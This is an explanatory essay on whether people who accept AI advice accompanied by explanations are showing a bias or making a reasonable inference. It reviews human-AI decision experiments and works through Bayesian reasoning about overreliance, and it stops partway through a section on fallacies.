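# Is accepting explained AI advice a bias or a reasonable inference?

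## What happens when an AI explains its advice, and what would make accepting it an error?

Many AI systems give advice and leave the decision to a person. A system may give a doctor an estimate of which patients will soon return to hospital, or give a judge an estimate of which defendants will reoffend. It can present its recommendation alone or add an explanation. *Explained advice* means a recommendation accompanied by reasons, highlighted features, examples or a written rationale.

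Part of the case for explainable AI, the branch of computer science that builds such accounts, has long been the hope that people who can see why a system recommends something will notice when the reasons make no sense. They should then follow the good advice and reject the bad. Experiments have cast doubt on this. People who see an explanation often agree with the AI more than people who don't, and in several experiments they agreed more with wrong recommendations as well as right ones.

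Researchers disagree about whether accepting explained AI advice is a bias or a reasonable inference. Some argue that explanations trigger a mental shortcut, in which the user sees that reasons are present and agrees without examining them. Others argue that a sensible person who gets reasons from a system with a decent record has grounds to agree, and will sometimes be wrong, as anyone who takes good advice will be. They disagree partly about the facts and partly about what "bias" means.

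### The usual experiment

Most of these experiments use a design from the psychology of advice-taking called the judge-advisor system. The participant is the judge and the AI is the advisor. The participant works through a series of cases whose right answers the researchers know. In each case, the participant answers alone, sees the AI's recommendation, and then gives a final answer. The researchers randomly assign participants to see the recommendation either alone or with an explanation, so a difference in behaviour between the groups comes from the explanation or from chance.

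The researchers then count *acceptances*, which are final answers that match the recommendation. Accepting a recommendation that turns out to be wrong is *overreliance by outcome*, the usual measure. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured it or something close to it. In 20 of them, participants gave a first answer before seeing the advice, and in four they saw the advice together with the case (some studies did both).

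If users record an answer before seeing the AI's advice, a researcher can see whether the advice changed their minds. Otherwise, a user who agrees with the AI might have given the same answer without it. The two experiments described below showed the advice from the start, so they measure acceptance but cannot directly measure the *reliance level*, which is how often users follow the AI when their own answer differs from it.

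Explanations come in a few main kinds. Highlighting marks the words or image regions that most influenced the prediction. A feature-importance display lists the inputs, such as a patient's age or a car's mileage, with a number or bar showing how much each one affected the result. An example-based explanation shows cases from the training data that resemble the current case or most influenced the prediction. A written rationale gives an argument for the recommendation in ordinary sentences, and language models can now produce one for almost any case. Many systems also show a confidence score, such as "87% sure". Researchers usually treat this score as separate from the explanation, and in some experiments every participant sees it.

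### Bansal and colleagues' experiment

By 2021 several studies had reported that explanations help people make better decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) reviewed these studies in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* and noticed that in every one the AI alone did better than the people it was helping. In one, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time. In a setting like that, anything that makes people defer to the AI will raise their accuracy, however little they understand.

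So the researchers built a test in which deferring to the AI would not be enough. The test used 50 beer reviews and 50 book reviews, which participants had to label as mostly positive or mostly negative, and 20 multiple-choice logic questions of the kind used in the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Without help, pilot participants scored 87% on the beer reviews, 85% on the book reviews and 67% on the logic questions. The researchers chose the reviews so that the AI, a version of RoBERTa (a small language model from 2019), would score 84% on each set. It scored 65% on the logic questions. For the reviews, they also paid a bonus to anyone who scored above 90%, which nobody could do just by copying the AI.

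They recruited 1,626 crowd workers, and after screening about 100 people completed each condition. Some worked alone. Some saw the recommendation with a confidence score. The rest saw the recommendation, the confidence score and an explanation, in one of three forms:

- support for the AI's answer only;
- support for the AI's answer and for the runner-up;
- an adaptive version, which added the case for the runner-up only when the AI's confidence was low.

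The explanations for the reviews were highlights made by a standard program called LIME or, in one condition, by one of the researchers. The explanations for the logic questions were written rationales of at most two sentences. A prep book supplied the reasoning for the correct answers, and one of the researchers wrote equally tidy arguments for the wrong ones. Participants learned after every case whether they had been right.

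On beer reviews, people who saw the AI's recommendations and confidence scores reached 89% accuracy, compared with 82% for people working alone and 84% for the AI alone. People given the same aids also beat both baselines on the other two tasks, books and logic questions. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy. With highlights supporting the AI's answer, accuracy on beer reviews was 88% (p = .24), and the differences for books (p = .22) and logic questions (p = .64) were not significant either. Adaptive explanations and the researcher's own highlights did no better.

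That flat total combined two opposite effects. On beer reviews and logic questions, people who saw an explanation of the AI's answer did better than the confidence-only group when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong. When there are only two possible answers, such as positive or negative, this means people accepted more of the AI's advice, both right and wrong. Bansal and colleagues summarized the finding as a rise in acceptance regardless of correctness, and most later work cites it that way.

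The summary is a little too broad. On book reviews, the explanations *improved* accuracy by 5% in the cases where the AI was wrong. The researchers suggest that most people could see the AI's mistakes on those reviews and so learned to discount it. Participants' accounts fit that explanation. Among those whose answers were coded, 30% of the people judging book reviews said they had mostly ignored the AI, compared with 23% for beer reviews and 11% for the logic questions. There were also few cases where the AI was wrong. With 84% accuracy on 50 reviews, it made eight mistakes, and it made seven on the logic questions, so a couple of unusually persuasive or unusually silly explanations could change the result.

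There is a further wrinkle in the beer result. The AI was right about five times as often as it was wrong. If the overall score barely moved, the loss on wrong advice must have been several times as large, in percentage points, as the gain on right advice. Some of that may be a ceiling effect, since people already accepted most of the right advice. But taken at face value it is worse than an even-handed push towards agreement, which would have raised the total. (A later reanalysis of these data, against the standard of an ideally rational user, reads them rather differently.)

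### Does the result hold elsewhere?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured effects in Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. People with AI help did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). Explanations made no significant difference to either comparison. In the second comparison, the 142 effect sizes with explanations averaged −0.25 and the 228 without averaged −0.21.

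Vaccaro and colleagues looked at performance, though, not at how often people accepted right or wrong advice. Their result therefore supports the 2021 experiment's finding of no overall change in performance, but does not test the changes in acceptance of right and wrong advice behind it. We would expect a null average effect if explanations did nothing, but also if they pushed people towards the AI and this improved performance in some experiments and worsened it in others.

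A reanalysis of the same 74 studies, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, grouped them by whether participants got feedback on their performance. Explanations with feedback were associated with teams that outperformed both the person alone and the AI alone, while explanations without feedback were associated with teams that fell short. This is a correlation across very different studies, and the paper calls for experiments that vary the feedback directly. In the 2021 experiment, participants who had both feedback and explanations beat both baselines, which fits the pattern, but so did participants who had feedback without explanations.

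Most of the AI systems in that literature are now old. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to search for papers and extract data, and gathered 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone (p = 0.002). The researchers describe the comparison as exploratory and did not correct for multiple comparisons. Beating unassisted people is also the easier test, because users will do better if they follow a stronger AI more often, even if they are no better at spotting its errors.

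To tell those two things apart, an experiment has to score people's answers separately for right and wrong advice. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether the asking price of a used car was reasonable or too high. Participants saw photographs, specifications and the answer given by GPT-5.1, a language model. Half of them also saw a short written explanation. Three car experts determined the right answers, and the researchers picked the listings so that the AI was right on 75% of them. Participants did not answer before seeing the AI's advice, and they got no feedback.

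With explanations, acceptance of right advice rose from 69.9% to 74.6%, and acceptance of wrong advice rose from 60.0% to 62.3%. The increase for wrong advice was too small to distinguish from chance. Mishra and colleagues found no measurable difference between the effects on right and wrong advice (p = .387), so the results don't show that explanations helped people tell the two apart. Each participant saw only about four pieces of wrong advice, so the study could have missed a modest difference.

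Even so, their score for "appropriate reliance" rose by about 2.9 percentage points. This score is only the share of final decisions that were correct. When an AI is right three times in four, a person who agrees with it more often will score higher even if the extra agreement falls on random cases.

The experiment's other treatment had a clearer effect. Along with the AI's overall verdict, half the participants (across both explanation groups) saw what the model had concluded from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone. This raised acceptance of right advice from 69.8% to 74.7% and cut overriding of wrong advice from 41.9% to 35.8%. The change came from listings where the two partial verdicts agreed, on which overriding of wrong advice fell from 37.5% to 25.0%. Participants treated agreement as informative, but it wasn't, because the researchers had balanced the listings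 so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the partial verdicts agreed. It is hard to blame participants much, since two sources that agree are usually better evidence than one, and without feedback they had no way to learn that this was an exception.

### Three meanings of "bias"

Critics who call the acceptance of explained advice a bias may have any of three complaints in mind, and papers slide between them easily.

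Accepting explained AI advice might be called an error for three reasons. The first is that the advice was wrong, and nearly all the figures above are of this kind. The second is that the user relied on *heuristic processing*, which means judging a message by a quick cue, such as the mere presence of reasons, without examining what it contains. A user can do this whether the advice is right or wrong. The third is *overreliance by benchmark*, which means accepting AI advice more often than an ideally rational user with the same information would.

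Suppose an AI and a user each judge the same 1,000 yes/no cases. The AI is right on 800 of them, and the user, working alone, is right on 700. Their errors are independent, meaning the AI is right equally often on the cases the user gets right and the cases the user gets wrong. Multiplying the rates gives the number of cases in each of the four combinations of right and wrong answers. For instance, both are right on 0.8 × 0.7 × 1,000 = 560 cases.

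| | User right | User wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI right** | 560 | 240 | 800 |
| **AI wrong** | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| **Total** | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

Because there are only two possible answers, the user and the AI agree whenever both are right or both are wrong, which happens in 620 cases. They disagree in the other 380, and the AI is right in 240 of those, or 63%.

A user who never looks at the AI's recommendations still counts as accepting 620 of them, 60 of them wrong, because the user reached the same answers independently. A user who always follows the AI accepts all 200 wrong recommendations but gets 800 cases right, 100 more than the user would alone. A user who could always tell who was right in a disagreement would get 940 right. The hope behind explainable AI is that explanations will move users part of the way from 800 to 940.

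For a user who cannot check the cases and knows only the two records, always going along is the best available policy. It produces 200 acceptances of wrong advice and no overreliance by benchmark whatever. The used-car experiment has something of this in it. Participants there accepted around 60% of the wrong advice, which looks like a lot of overreliance. But they also threw out right advice about twice as often as wrong, and the average score in every group lay between 61.8% and 66.9%, when plain obedience would have earned 75%. On the whole they followed the AI too little. (They had no feedback from which to learn how good it was, so this alone does not make them irrational.)

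Take one of the 380 disagreements in which the correct answer is no. The user first answers no, but the AI answers yes and gives three sentences of reasons. The user sees that there are reasons and switches to yes without reading them.

The user took a shortcut and ended up with the wrong answer, which an experimenter would score as overreliance. But switching was still the better choice, because the AI is right in 63% of such disagreements. An ideal user who knew only the two records would also have switched.

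Changing one detail of the case at a time shows that the complaints are separate. If the right answer had been yes, there would be no error, but the user's thinking would have been just as lazy. If the user had read the three sentences twice and found them persuasive, there would be no shortcut, but the answer would still be wrong. Now suppose the three sentences contained a plain misreading of the case that any reader would have caught. An ideal user takes account of everything on the screen and so would have stayed with no. Accepting the advice would then also be a failure by the benchmark, even though the records of the user and the AI are unchanged. The unread sentences matter only if they would have looked different had the AI been right.

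## What is the case that explanations work as a mental shortcut?

The user in the last example saw three sentences of reasons and switched answers without reading them. On the shortcut view, most people treat explained advice this way most of the time. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) gives roughly the following reasoning.

1. Examining an explanation takes effort. People avoid mental effort when they can, so a user with dozens of cases to get through will rarely examine each recommendation.
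2. Instead, the user forms a general impression of how competent the AI is and goes by that.
3. Explanations improve this impression just by being there. A system that offers reasons looks as though it knows what it is doing.
4. The user therefore accepts more advice. Since nobody has weighed the reasons, the extra acceptances include wrong advice as well as right.

Proponents of the shortcut view cite an experiment by Bansal and colleagues as evidence that the mere presence of an explanation is enough to make people accept advice. In that experiment, explanations mostly raised acceptance of right and wrong advice alike. But people who read every word and were convinced by the argument would have produced the same result, because the rationales for wrong answers to the logic questions were as tidy as those for right ones.

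The argument draws on dual-process theory, which divides thinking into two kinds. System 1 is fast and automatic and relies on rules of thumb, or heuristics. System 2 is slow and deliberate, and people seldom use it because it takes effort. Heuristics work well for most everyday decisions but fail in predictable ways. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos add that fast thinking is not always a fault, since much of an expert's skill lies in recognising patterns without working through them. They criticise the designers of explainable AI for assuming that users would apply System 2 to every explanation.

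If the argument is right, three things should follow:

- The content of the reasons should matter little. Random or empty explanations should raise acceptance about as much as good ones.
- People should look less closely at the case itself when the advice comes with an explanation.
- Explanations should have less effect on people who have to stop and think.

### Do bad reasons work as well as good ones?

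The idea that any reason will do is older than explainable AI. In 1978 the psychologist Ellen Langer and two colleagues ran an experiment in which someone at a photocopier asked a favour and gave a real reason, an empty one (needing to make copies) or none. According to *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI* (Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert, 2019), people complied significantly less when they heard no reason, and the empty reason worked nearly as well as the real one. Langer attributed this to "mindlessness", meaning that people automatically follow a script of complying when they are given a reason.

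The copier study is a weak basis for claims about AI advice, though. There is no right answer to whether to grant a favour, so participants could not make the mistake of accepting wrong advice. The effect also depended on low stakes. When complying had larger consequences, an informative reason worked better than a nonsensical one. A doctor deciding whether to send a patient home presumably faces larger consequences too.

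Lai and Tan (2019), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, tested this much more directly. In their experiment on fake hotel reviews, mentioned earlier, the AI was right 87% of the time and people working alone did no better than chance. Each group had 80 crowd workers, who each judged 20 reviews. One group saw only the AI's answer. Another also saw a heatmap that shaded the ten words with the most weight in the model. For a third, the ten shaded words were chosen at random. None of these groups was told how accurate the AI was.

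People followed the AI in 78.7% of cases with the real heatmap and in 73.4% with the random one. The random heatmap still raised acceptance significantly compared with showing the AI's answer alone.

The accuracy figures make it possible to estimate how much each kind of shading added. Let *F* be the share of all advice that a group followed, and *w* the share of wrong advice that it followed. The AI was wrong on 13% of reviews. Participants got a review right either by following right advice, which happened in *F* − 0.13*w* of cases, or by rejecting wrong advice, which happened in 0.13(1 − *w*). Adding the two gives

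accuracy = *F* + 0.13 − 0.26*w*.

Every group followed right advice more often than wrong, so *w* was smaller than *F*. People who saw only the answer were right 61.9% of the time, so by the equation, their *F* was at most 66%. Random shading therefore raised acceptance by at least 7 percentage points and real shading by at least 12, which means random shading produced more than half of the real heatmap's effect.

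This is the best evidence for the shortcut argument. Awkwardly, though, the meaningless shading also made people better at the task, because they deferred more to an AI that outperformed them. The same equation gives an accuracy of 67% or more with random shading, at least five points higher than with the answer alone.

Lai and Tan found a similar effect with numbers. They told some groups, falsely, that the AI was right only 50% of the time, which is no better than a coin toss on a two-way question. These groups followed the AI *more* than people who saw no figure at all. Adding that the AI was "correct 5 out of 10 times" lowered acceptance by about 10 points, to a level Lai and Tan could not distinguish from showing no figure. So people's insensitivity to content may come partly from failing to understand it rather than from not looking at it.

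Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, tested bad visual explanations. They had 1,058 crowd workers guess people's ages from photographs, most of them with the help of a neural network's guess. Some also saw a saliency map, which highlights pixels in an image. Good maps came from the network that made the guess and focused on the eyes and the lines of the face. Spurious maps came from a second network, trained on doctored photographs so that it also picked up on the background. Random maps marked patches near the edge of the picture and missed the face. The guess came from the first network regardless of which map was shown.

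People were off by 10.0 years on average when working alone and by 8.4 years when they saw the network's guess. With maps added to the guess, the average error was 8.0 years for good maps, 8.5 for spurious maps and 8.7 for random maps. These errors didn't differ significantly from one another or from the error with the guess alone. The maps also didn't measurably change how closely people followed the network. People rated the random maps 4.71 out of 7 for being easy to understand and seeming reasonable, compared with 5.37 for the good maps.

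The quality of the explanation made no measurable difference in this study, as the shortcut argument predicts. But showing an explanation at all made no measurable difference either, and it should have if people use explanations as a shortcut. People may have ignored the maps and judged the AI by its age guesses. One participant who saw random maps wrote that the AI "did a poor job recognizing face or features but the ages sound mostly correct". That person noticed that the explanation was bad and judged the advice another way. The study's estimates were also too imprecise to rule out a sizeable loss of trust in response to random maps.

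The experiment by Papenmeier and colleagues found that meaningless explanations could lower trust in a classifier. The 286 participants who gave usable answers judged whether each of 15 tweets was offensive, first alone and then with a classifier that was right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time. Some saw highlights on the four words that had driven the classifier's decision, some saw highlights on four random words, and some saw no highlights. With the 76% classifier, average trust on a questionnaire was 2.6 without highlights, 2.6 with real ones and 2.2 with random ones, a significant drop. With the 97% classifier, both kinds of highlight lowered reported trust. Neither kind raised trust in the classifier that was nearly always wrong.

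People's behaviour didn't match their questionnaires. When the 97% classifier gave a wrong answer, people who had started with the right answer abandoned it 6% of the time without highlights, 17% with random highlights and 36% with real ones. The people who reported the most trust were the hardest to mislead. Papenmeier and colleagues suggest that people are in a mindful state when they fill in a questionnaire but a mindless one when they make their choices. That may be so, but each condition had only about 32 people, who each saw roughly one wrong answer from this classifier. The paper describes the behavioural results as ambiguous.

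*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) reports clearer evidence that content mattered. Crowd workers judged whether the fat on a plate of food exceeded a given share, with help from a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. The same 65 people saw two kinds of explanation: a list of the ingredients the AI had recognised, and four photographs of plates it treated as similar. When the AI was right, people did about equally well with both. When it was wrong, they were right 63% of the time with the photographs and 48% with the lists (p = .01). If they had responded only to the presence of an explanation, they would have done equally well with both kinds.

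Taken strictly, the prediction about content fails. But Lai and Tan's random heatmap is good evidence for a weaker claim, that an explanation's presence can have an effect of its own, in addition to any effect of its content, although the age-estimation study shows that this effect doesn't appear everywhere.

### Do explanations draw attention away from the case?

Acceptance rates don't show what people looked at, so Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, gave eye-tracking glasses to 16 hospital staff, 12 of whom planned shifts at work. The staff accepted or declined six suggested changes to a shift plan, such as giving a particular nurse a day off. They did this once with bare suggestions and once with a short reason under each, such as "reduction of overstaffing".

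When the reasons were shown, the median share of viewing time staff spent on the shift plan fell from 71.2% to 63.5%, while the share spent on the suggestions and their reasons rose from 18.8% to 23.7%. Both changes were significant. The average number of suggestions staff accepted, out of six, hardly changed, rising from 4.44 to 4.50. Rollwagen and colleagues conclude that reading the reasons took the place of checking the plan, and that staff treated the reasons as reassurance without evaluating them as evidence.

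The measurements don't fully support that conclusion. The reasons add text to read, so the plan's share of viewing time would fall even if people checked the plan as before. The average time spent on the plan did drop, from about 124 to 104 seconds, but the paper does not treat the changes in absolute time as reliable. A planner who reads a phrase like "reduction of overstaffing" also knows what to look for, so a shorter look may have been better aimed. Three participants never noticed the reasons. Most importantly, acceptance did not rise, so the study offers possible evidence that people checked less, but none that they agreed more. The researchers did not score the suggestions as right or wrong, so the study cannot show whether less checking did any harm.

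Time per case is a cruder measure of attention. Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, used it to test whether the experiments make people lazy. Participants in such experiments often work through 20 to 50 similar cases in a row, which is tedious and unlike many real jobs. Zhang and colleagues had 47 people match 50 short biographies to occupations with the help of a classifier. They put one wrong prediction in every block of five so that they could also track how often people accepted wrong predictions as the series went on.

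As people worked through the biographies, they spent less time on each one and generally agreed with the AI more. Among those who did all 50 in one sitting, the fitted rate of accepting wrong predictions rose from about 47% in the first block to about 60% in the last. Explanations had no significant overall effect on acceptance.

If tedium were the cause, shorter sessions should have helped. But when the researchers split the work into ten short sessions, at least an hour apart, for about half the participants, those participants accepted wrong predictions slightly more often on average. Many of them found ten sessions annoying, so splitting the work may not have made it less tedious. It is therefore still unclear how much of the complacency researchers observe comes from long runs of trials. The trend could also reflect a reasonable inference, because by the end people had seen the AI get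 four out of five biographies right, which gave them some reason to check less.

### What happens when people have to think?

If people accept explained advice because they aren't thinking about it, making them think should change whether they accept it. Designers call a device meant to do this a *cognitive forcing function*. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to fields such as medicine and aviation, where staff use checklists or have to consider an alternative diagnosis before settling on one.

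Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three such devices on 199 crowd workers. Participants saw photographs of meals and had to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates from a list of about ten, then choose a substitute for it. A simulated AI gave advice, listed the ingredients it had recognised and showed figures for each substitute it suggested. On a quarter of the meals, it missed the main source of carbohydrates and recommended replacing a different ingredient.

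The two ordinary designs showed the advice and explanation immediately, and one of them added a confidence score whenever the AI was unsure. In the three forcing designs, people had to click a button to see the advice, answer for themselves first, or wait 30 seconds. Each person tried two designs. The table shows how well they picked the ingredient.

| | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
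|---|---|---|---|
| **Right ingredient, all meals** | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| **Right ingredient, when the AI was wrong** | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| **Accepted the AI's ingredient, when it was wrong** | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing significantly cut acceptance of wrong advice, by 16 points, but people still did much worse on those meals than people with no AI. Overall accuracy did not change significantly. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, the figures imply that accuracy on the other three quarters fell from about 72% to about 67%. That loss is smaller than the fall in acceptance of wrong advice, so forcing seems to have done more than make people likelier to reject any advice. But because the AI gave right advice on three times as many meals, the loss roughly cancelled out the gain.

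These results fit the shortcut argument without quite testing it. The prediction was that explanations would have less effect on people who stop to think, but the experiment had no group who got advice without an explanation, which is needed to check that. The forcing designs also changed more than how much people thought. People who had to click for advice could skip it, and people who answered first had an answer of their own to stick to. Either would reduce acceptance even if nobody read the explanations more carefully.

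One result is hard to reconcile with this argument. The researchers measured how much participants enjoy effortful thinking, a trait called need for cognition, and split them into two halves by score. In the ordinary designs, the half who enjoyed thinking more accepted the AI's wrong ingredient 77% of the time, compared with 50% for the other half. If reluctance to think were the cause, the half who enjoyed thinking less would be expected to accept it more often. Part of the gap arises because that half more often picked a wrong ingredient of their own, and the paper doesn't test whether the gap is statistically significant. With forcing, the rates fell to 57% and 37%, and the drop was significant only for the half who enjoyed thinking more.

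People also rated the forcing designs as more complex than the ordinary ones (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). They trusted and liked the forcing designs slightly less, though these differences were not significant across the whole group. They were significant among people who enjoyed thinking, the group that gained most from forcing. This matters to anyone building such a design into a real product, since people can stop using a product they dislike.

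The 2020 food experiment provides a different kind of evidence that people don't normally give explanations their full attention. Of the online participants who made their own decisions about the plates, 63% preferred ingredient lists to photographs as explanations. In a separate online experiment, participants had to predict the AI's decisions, which was hard to do without studying its explanations, and 62% preferred photographs. When 11 people did the original task in person while thinking aloud, eight of them also preferred photographs. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that talking through each decision made people examine explanations they would otherwise have skimmed. The think-aloud group was very small and mostly graduate students, so the reversal between the two online experiments is stronger evidence.

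### What can evidence about process show about rationality?

Suppose the shortcut argument is right about Lai and Tan's participants, and random shading swayed them because it looked competent. This is poor reasoning, since the words they relied on had no bearing on the answer. But the participants could not tell fake reviews from real ones, so they would have done best to follow the AI every time. By prompting heuristic processing, the shading moved them closer to doing that, though they still accepted too little advice.

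Careful thought doesn't guarantee a better result either, as the unchanged total in the meals experiment showed.

Evidence about how people use explanations helps predict what they will do when the AI or its explanations get worse. Imagine two users who each accept 80% of an AI's advice. One reads the reasons and usually finds nothing wrong with them, while the other doesn't check the reasons and is satisfied that the AI gave some. If the AI starts to give explanations with visible mistakes, only the first user will accept less of its advice. An experiment with deliberately bad explanations could therefore tell these users apart, which their acceptance rates with the good AI could not.

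Whether the second user is being irrational *now* depends on what the explanations contain. In the meals experiment, the AI's list of recognised ingredients left out the main source of carbohydrates whenever the advice was wrong, and anyone who compared the list with the photograph could have noticed. Yet people using the ordinary designs did far worse on those meals than people with no AI. An ideal user would have caught many more of these mistakes, so by that benchmark this looks like real overreliance, unless comparing the list with the photograph took more effort than it was worth. With the random heatmap, reading the explanation carefully would not have helped, because the shaded words looked the same whether the AI was right or wrong.

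## When is an explanation evidence that the advice is right?

Other explanations may be more useful than random shading. Accepting explained advice may be a reasonable inference, because an explanation, or the fact that a system offers one, can be evidence that the advice is right.

A user can treat an explanation as evidence that the advice is right in two ways. In the *system-level inference*, the user reasons that systems that explain themselves have usually been right, so this one probably is too. In the *answer-level inference*, the user reasons that this particular explanation makes this answer more likely to be right. Only the answer-level inference depends on what the explanation contains, so a user can make the system-level inference without reading the explanation.

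### Weighing an explanation with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change someone's confidence. It is simplest in odds. If the AI is right in three cases for every one in which it is wrong, the odds that it is right are 3 to 1, or 75%. The rule is then

odds after seeing a cue = odds before × likelihood ratio.

The *likelihood ratio* is the cue's frequency among right recommendations divided by its frequency among wrong ones. *Argument Content and Argument Source* (Hahn, Harris and Corner, 2009) describes it as a natural measure of how informative the evidence is. Confidence should rise if the ratio is above 1, fall if it is below 1, and stay the same if it is exactly 1, because the cue is then equally common among right and wrong recommendations.

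In the example of 1,000 yes/no cases, the AI was right in 240 of the 380 disagreements and wrong in 140, so the odds that it is right in a disagreement are 12 to 7, a probability of 63%. Suppose the user finds 90% of the explanations for right answers convincing, but only 60% of those for wrong answers. The likelihood ratio of a convincing explanation is then 90/60, or 1.5.

| | AI right | AI wrong | Total | Chance that the AI is right |
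|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Convincing explanation** | 216 | 84 | 300 | 72% |
| **Unconvincing explanation** | 24 | 56 | 80 | 30% |
| **All disagreements** | 240 | 140 | 380 | 63% |

A convincing explanation raises the odds that the advice is right from 12:7 to 18:7, or 72%. An unconvincing one has a likelihood ratio of 10/40 and lowers them to 3:7, or 30%. The unconvincing explanation is stronger evidence because the AI nearly always convinces the user when it is right.

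An ideal user would follow the AI in the 300 disagreements where its explanation was convincing and keep their own answer in the other 80. They would get 832 of the 1,000 cases right, compared with 800 for someone who always followed the AI. They would also give up a right answer for a wrong one 84 times. These 84 cases count as overreliance by outcome but not by benchmark.

Now suppose the explanations for wrong answers are just as good, so the user finds 90% of both kinds convincing. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and the AI's chance of being right stays at 63% whether or not the explanation convinces the user. But the user would feel just as convinced as before. Nobody can work out the likelihood ratio from one good explanation, because it also depends on how often explanations for wrong answers are convincing. To learn that, a user needs feedback or some other experience of the system's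 mistakes.

The calculation also assumes that the 90% and 60% hold when the user and the AI disagree, and they may not. If the two disagree on a yes/no question and the AI is wrong, the user was right and probably had some idea why. The user may then find the AI's explanation less convincing than on a question that had confused them, which would raise the ratio. But if the AI is right, the user started with a wrong answer and may resist a good explanation, which would lower the ratio.

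### What can a user infer about the system?

The system-level inference holds only if accurate systems provide explanations more often than inaccurate ones and the user does not already know how accurate this system is.

Suppose a user meets an unfamiliar AI system. Half of all such systems are good and give the right answer 80% of the time, and the other half are poor and give it 50% of the time. Without further information, the user should expect the system to be right 65% of the time. If 80% of the good systems explain their advice and 40% of the poor ones do, an explanation has a likelihood ratio of 2 and raises the chance that the system is good from one half to two thirds. The user should then expect it to be right 70% of the time, which is a modest gain. If every system explains its advice, the ratio is 1 and the user should still expect 65%.

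Accurate systems may once have been more likely to come with explanations, if the developers who took the trouble to add them were also more careful. That is harder to believe now that a developer can have a language model write a rationale for any system's output.

The inference is also no longer justified once the user knows the AI's record. Someone who has watched a system get 800 of 1,000 cases right can judge its accuracy far better from that record than from the fact that it gives reasons. Participants in Bansal and colleagues' experiment got feedback, so by the later cases they had little reason to judge the AI by whether it gave explanations.

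Other participants have a better reason for accepting explained advice. Researchers decide at random who sees explanations, so whether an explanation appears is unrelated to the AI's accuracy, but participants see only one version of the screen and may not realize this. If explained advice has been better than unexplained advice in their experience, it is sensible for them to infer that it is better here too, even though random assignment has removed the reason for that inference. The people in the used-car experiment were in a similar position when they trusted partial verdicts that agreed.

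The system-level inference would also raise acceptance of both right and wrong advice, because it is about the system rather than any particular case. Acceptance rates alone therefore cannot distinguish it from a mental shortcut. Researchers could test for the difference by telling participants the AI's track record and that a coin toss decided who would see explanations. Participants who were making an inference about the system should then stop giving weight to the presence of reasons, while those who were responding to a cue out of habit might continue to do so.

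### A high level of acceptance and a rise in acceptance

A common defence of people who accept an AI's explained advice is that the AI has a good record. This is a good defence of how much advice they accept, because always following the AI can be the best policy for a user who cannot check its advice.

But the AI's record does not justify accepting its advice more often when explanations appear. The record is the same with or without them, so a user who knows it should follow the advice equally often in both conditions. If the explanations have a likelihood ratio of 1, they give the user no reason to accept the advice more often.

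Even informative explanations cannot raise a rational user's average confidence. In the table, confidence goes up to 72% in 300 cases and down to 30% in 80, and the average over all 380 is still 63%. This holds for any evidence, because a rational person who expected their average confidence to be different afterwards should have changed their mind already. A user whose confidence rises at every explanation is therefore counting something that isn't evidence. The same rule applies when a user judges a system's accuracy by whether it explains itself. Anyone who expects 70% accuracy from the systems that do should expect only 57.5% from those that don't.

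*Acceptance* can rise without any such mistake, because it is a yes-or-no choice. Suppose a user thinks the AI has a 45% chance of being right when they disagree. Without explanations, they should never follow it. If an explanation is 1.5 times as likely to be convincing when the AI is right as when it is wrong, a convincing one raises that chance to 55%, and the user should follow the AI. They would then accept more advice than before, though their average confidence in it would be the same.

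An uninformative explanation can still help by correcting a user's excessive reliance on their own judgment. Suppose a user in the running example follows the AI in 60% of disagreements, and explanations raise this to 75% whether or not the AI is right.

| | Follows AI in 60% of disagreements | Follows AI in 75% of disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| **Right decisions, all 1,000 cases** | 760 | 775 |
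| **Wrong answers accepted in disagreements** | 84 | 105 |

The user accepts 36 more right answers and 21 more wrong ones. One researcher could correctly report that explanations raised overreliance by a quarter, and another that they improved accuracy. The user has no good reason to change, but was following the AI too rarely before, so the change improves the user's results.

With a worse AI, the same change does harm. If the AI is right in only 600 cases and the user in 700, with independent errors as before, they disagree in 460 cases and the AI is right in 180 of them. Following the AI in 75% of these disagreements instead of 60% then cuts the number of right decisions from 640 to 625, even though the explanations and the user's response to them are the same as before. An increase like this helps only if the user was underrating the AI, and they can't tell from the explanation whether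 they were.

### Is "the AI gave reasons" a fallacy?

Over the past two decades, some psychologists have argued that many of the arguments critical thinking textbooks list as fallacies, such as appeals to authority and arguments from ignorance, are bad only in some circumstances. They have used probability theory to identify those circumstances. "I agreed because the AI gave reasons" looks like it belongs on the same lists.

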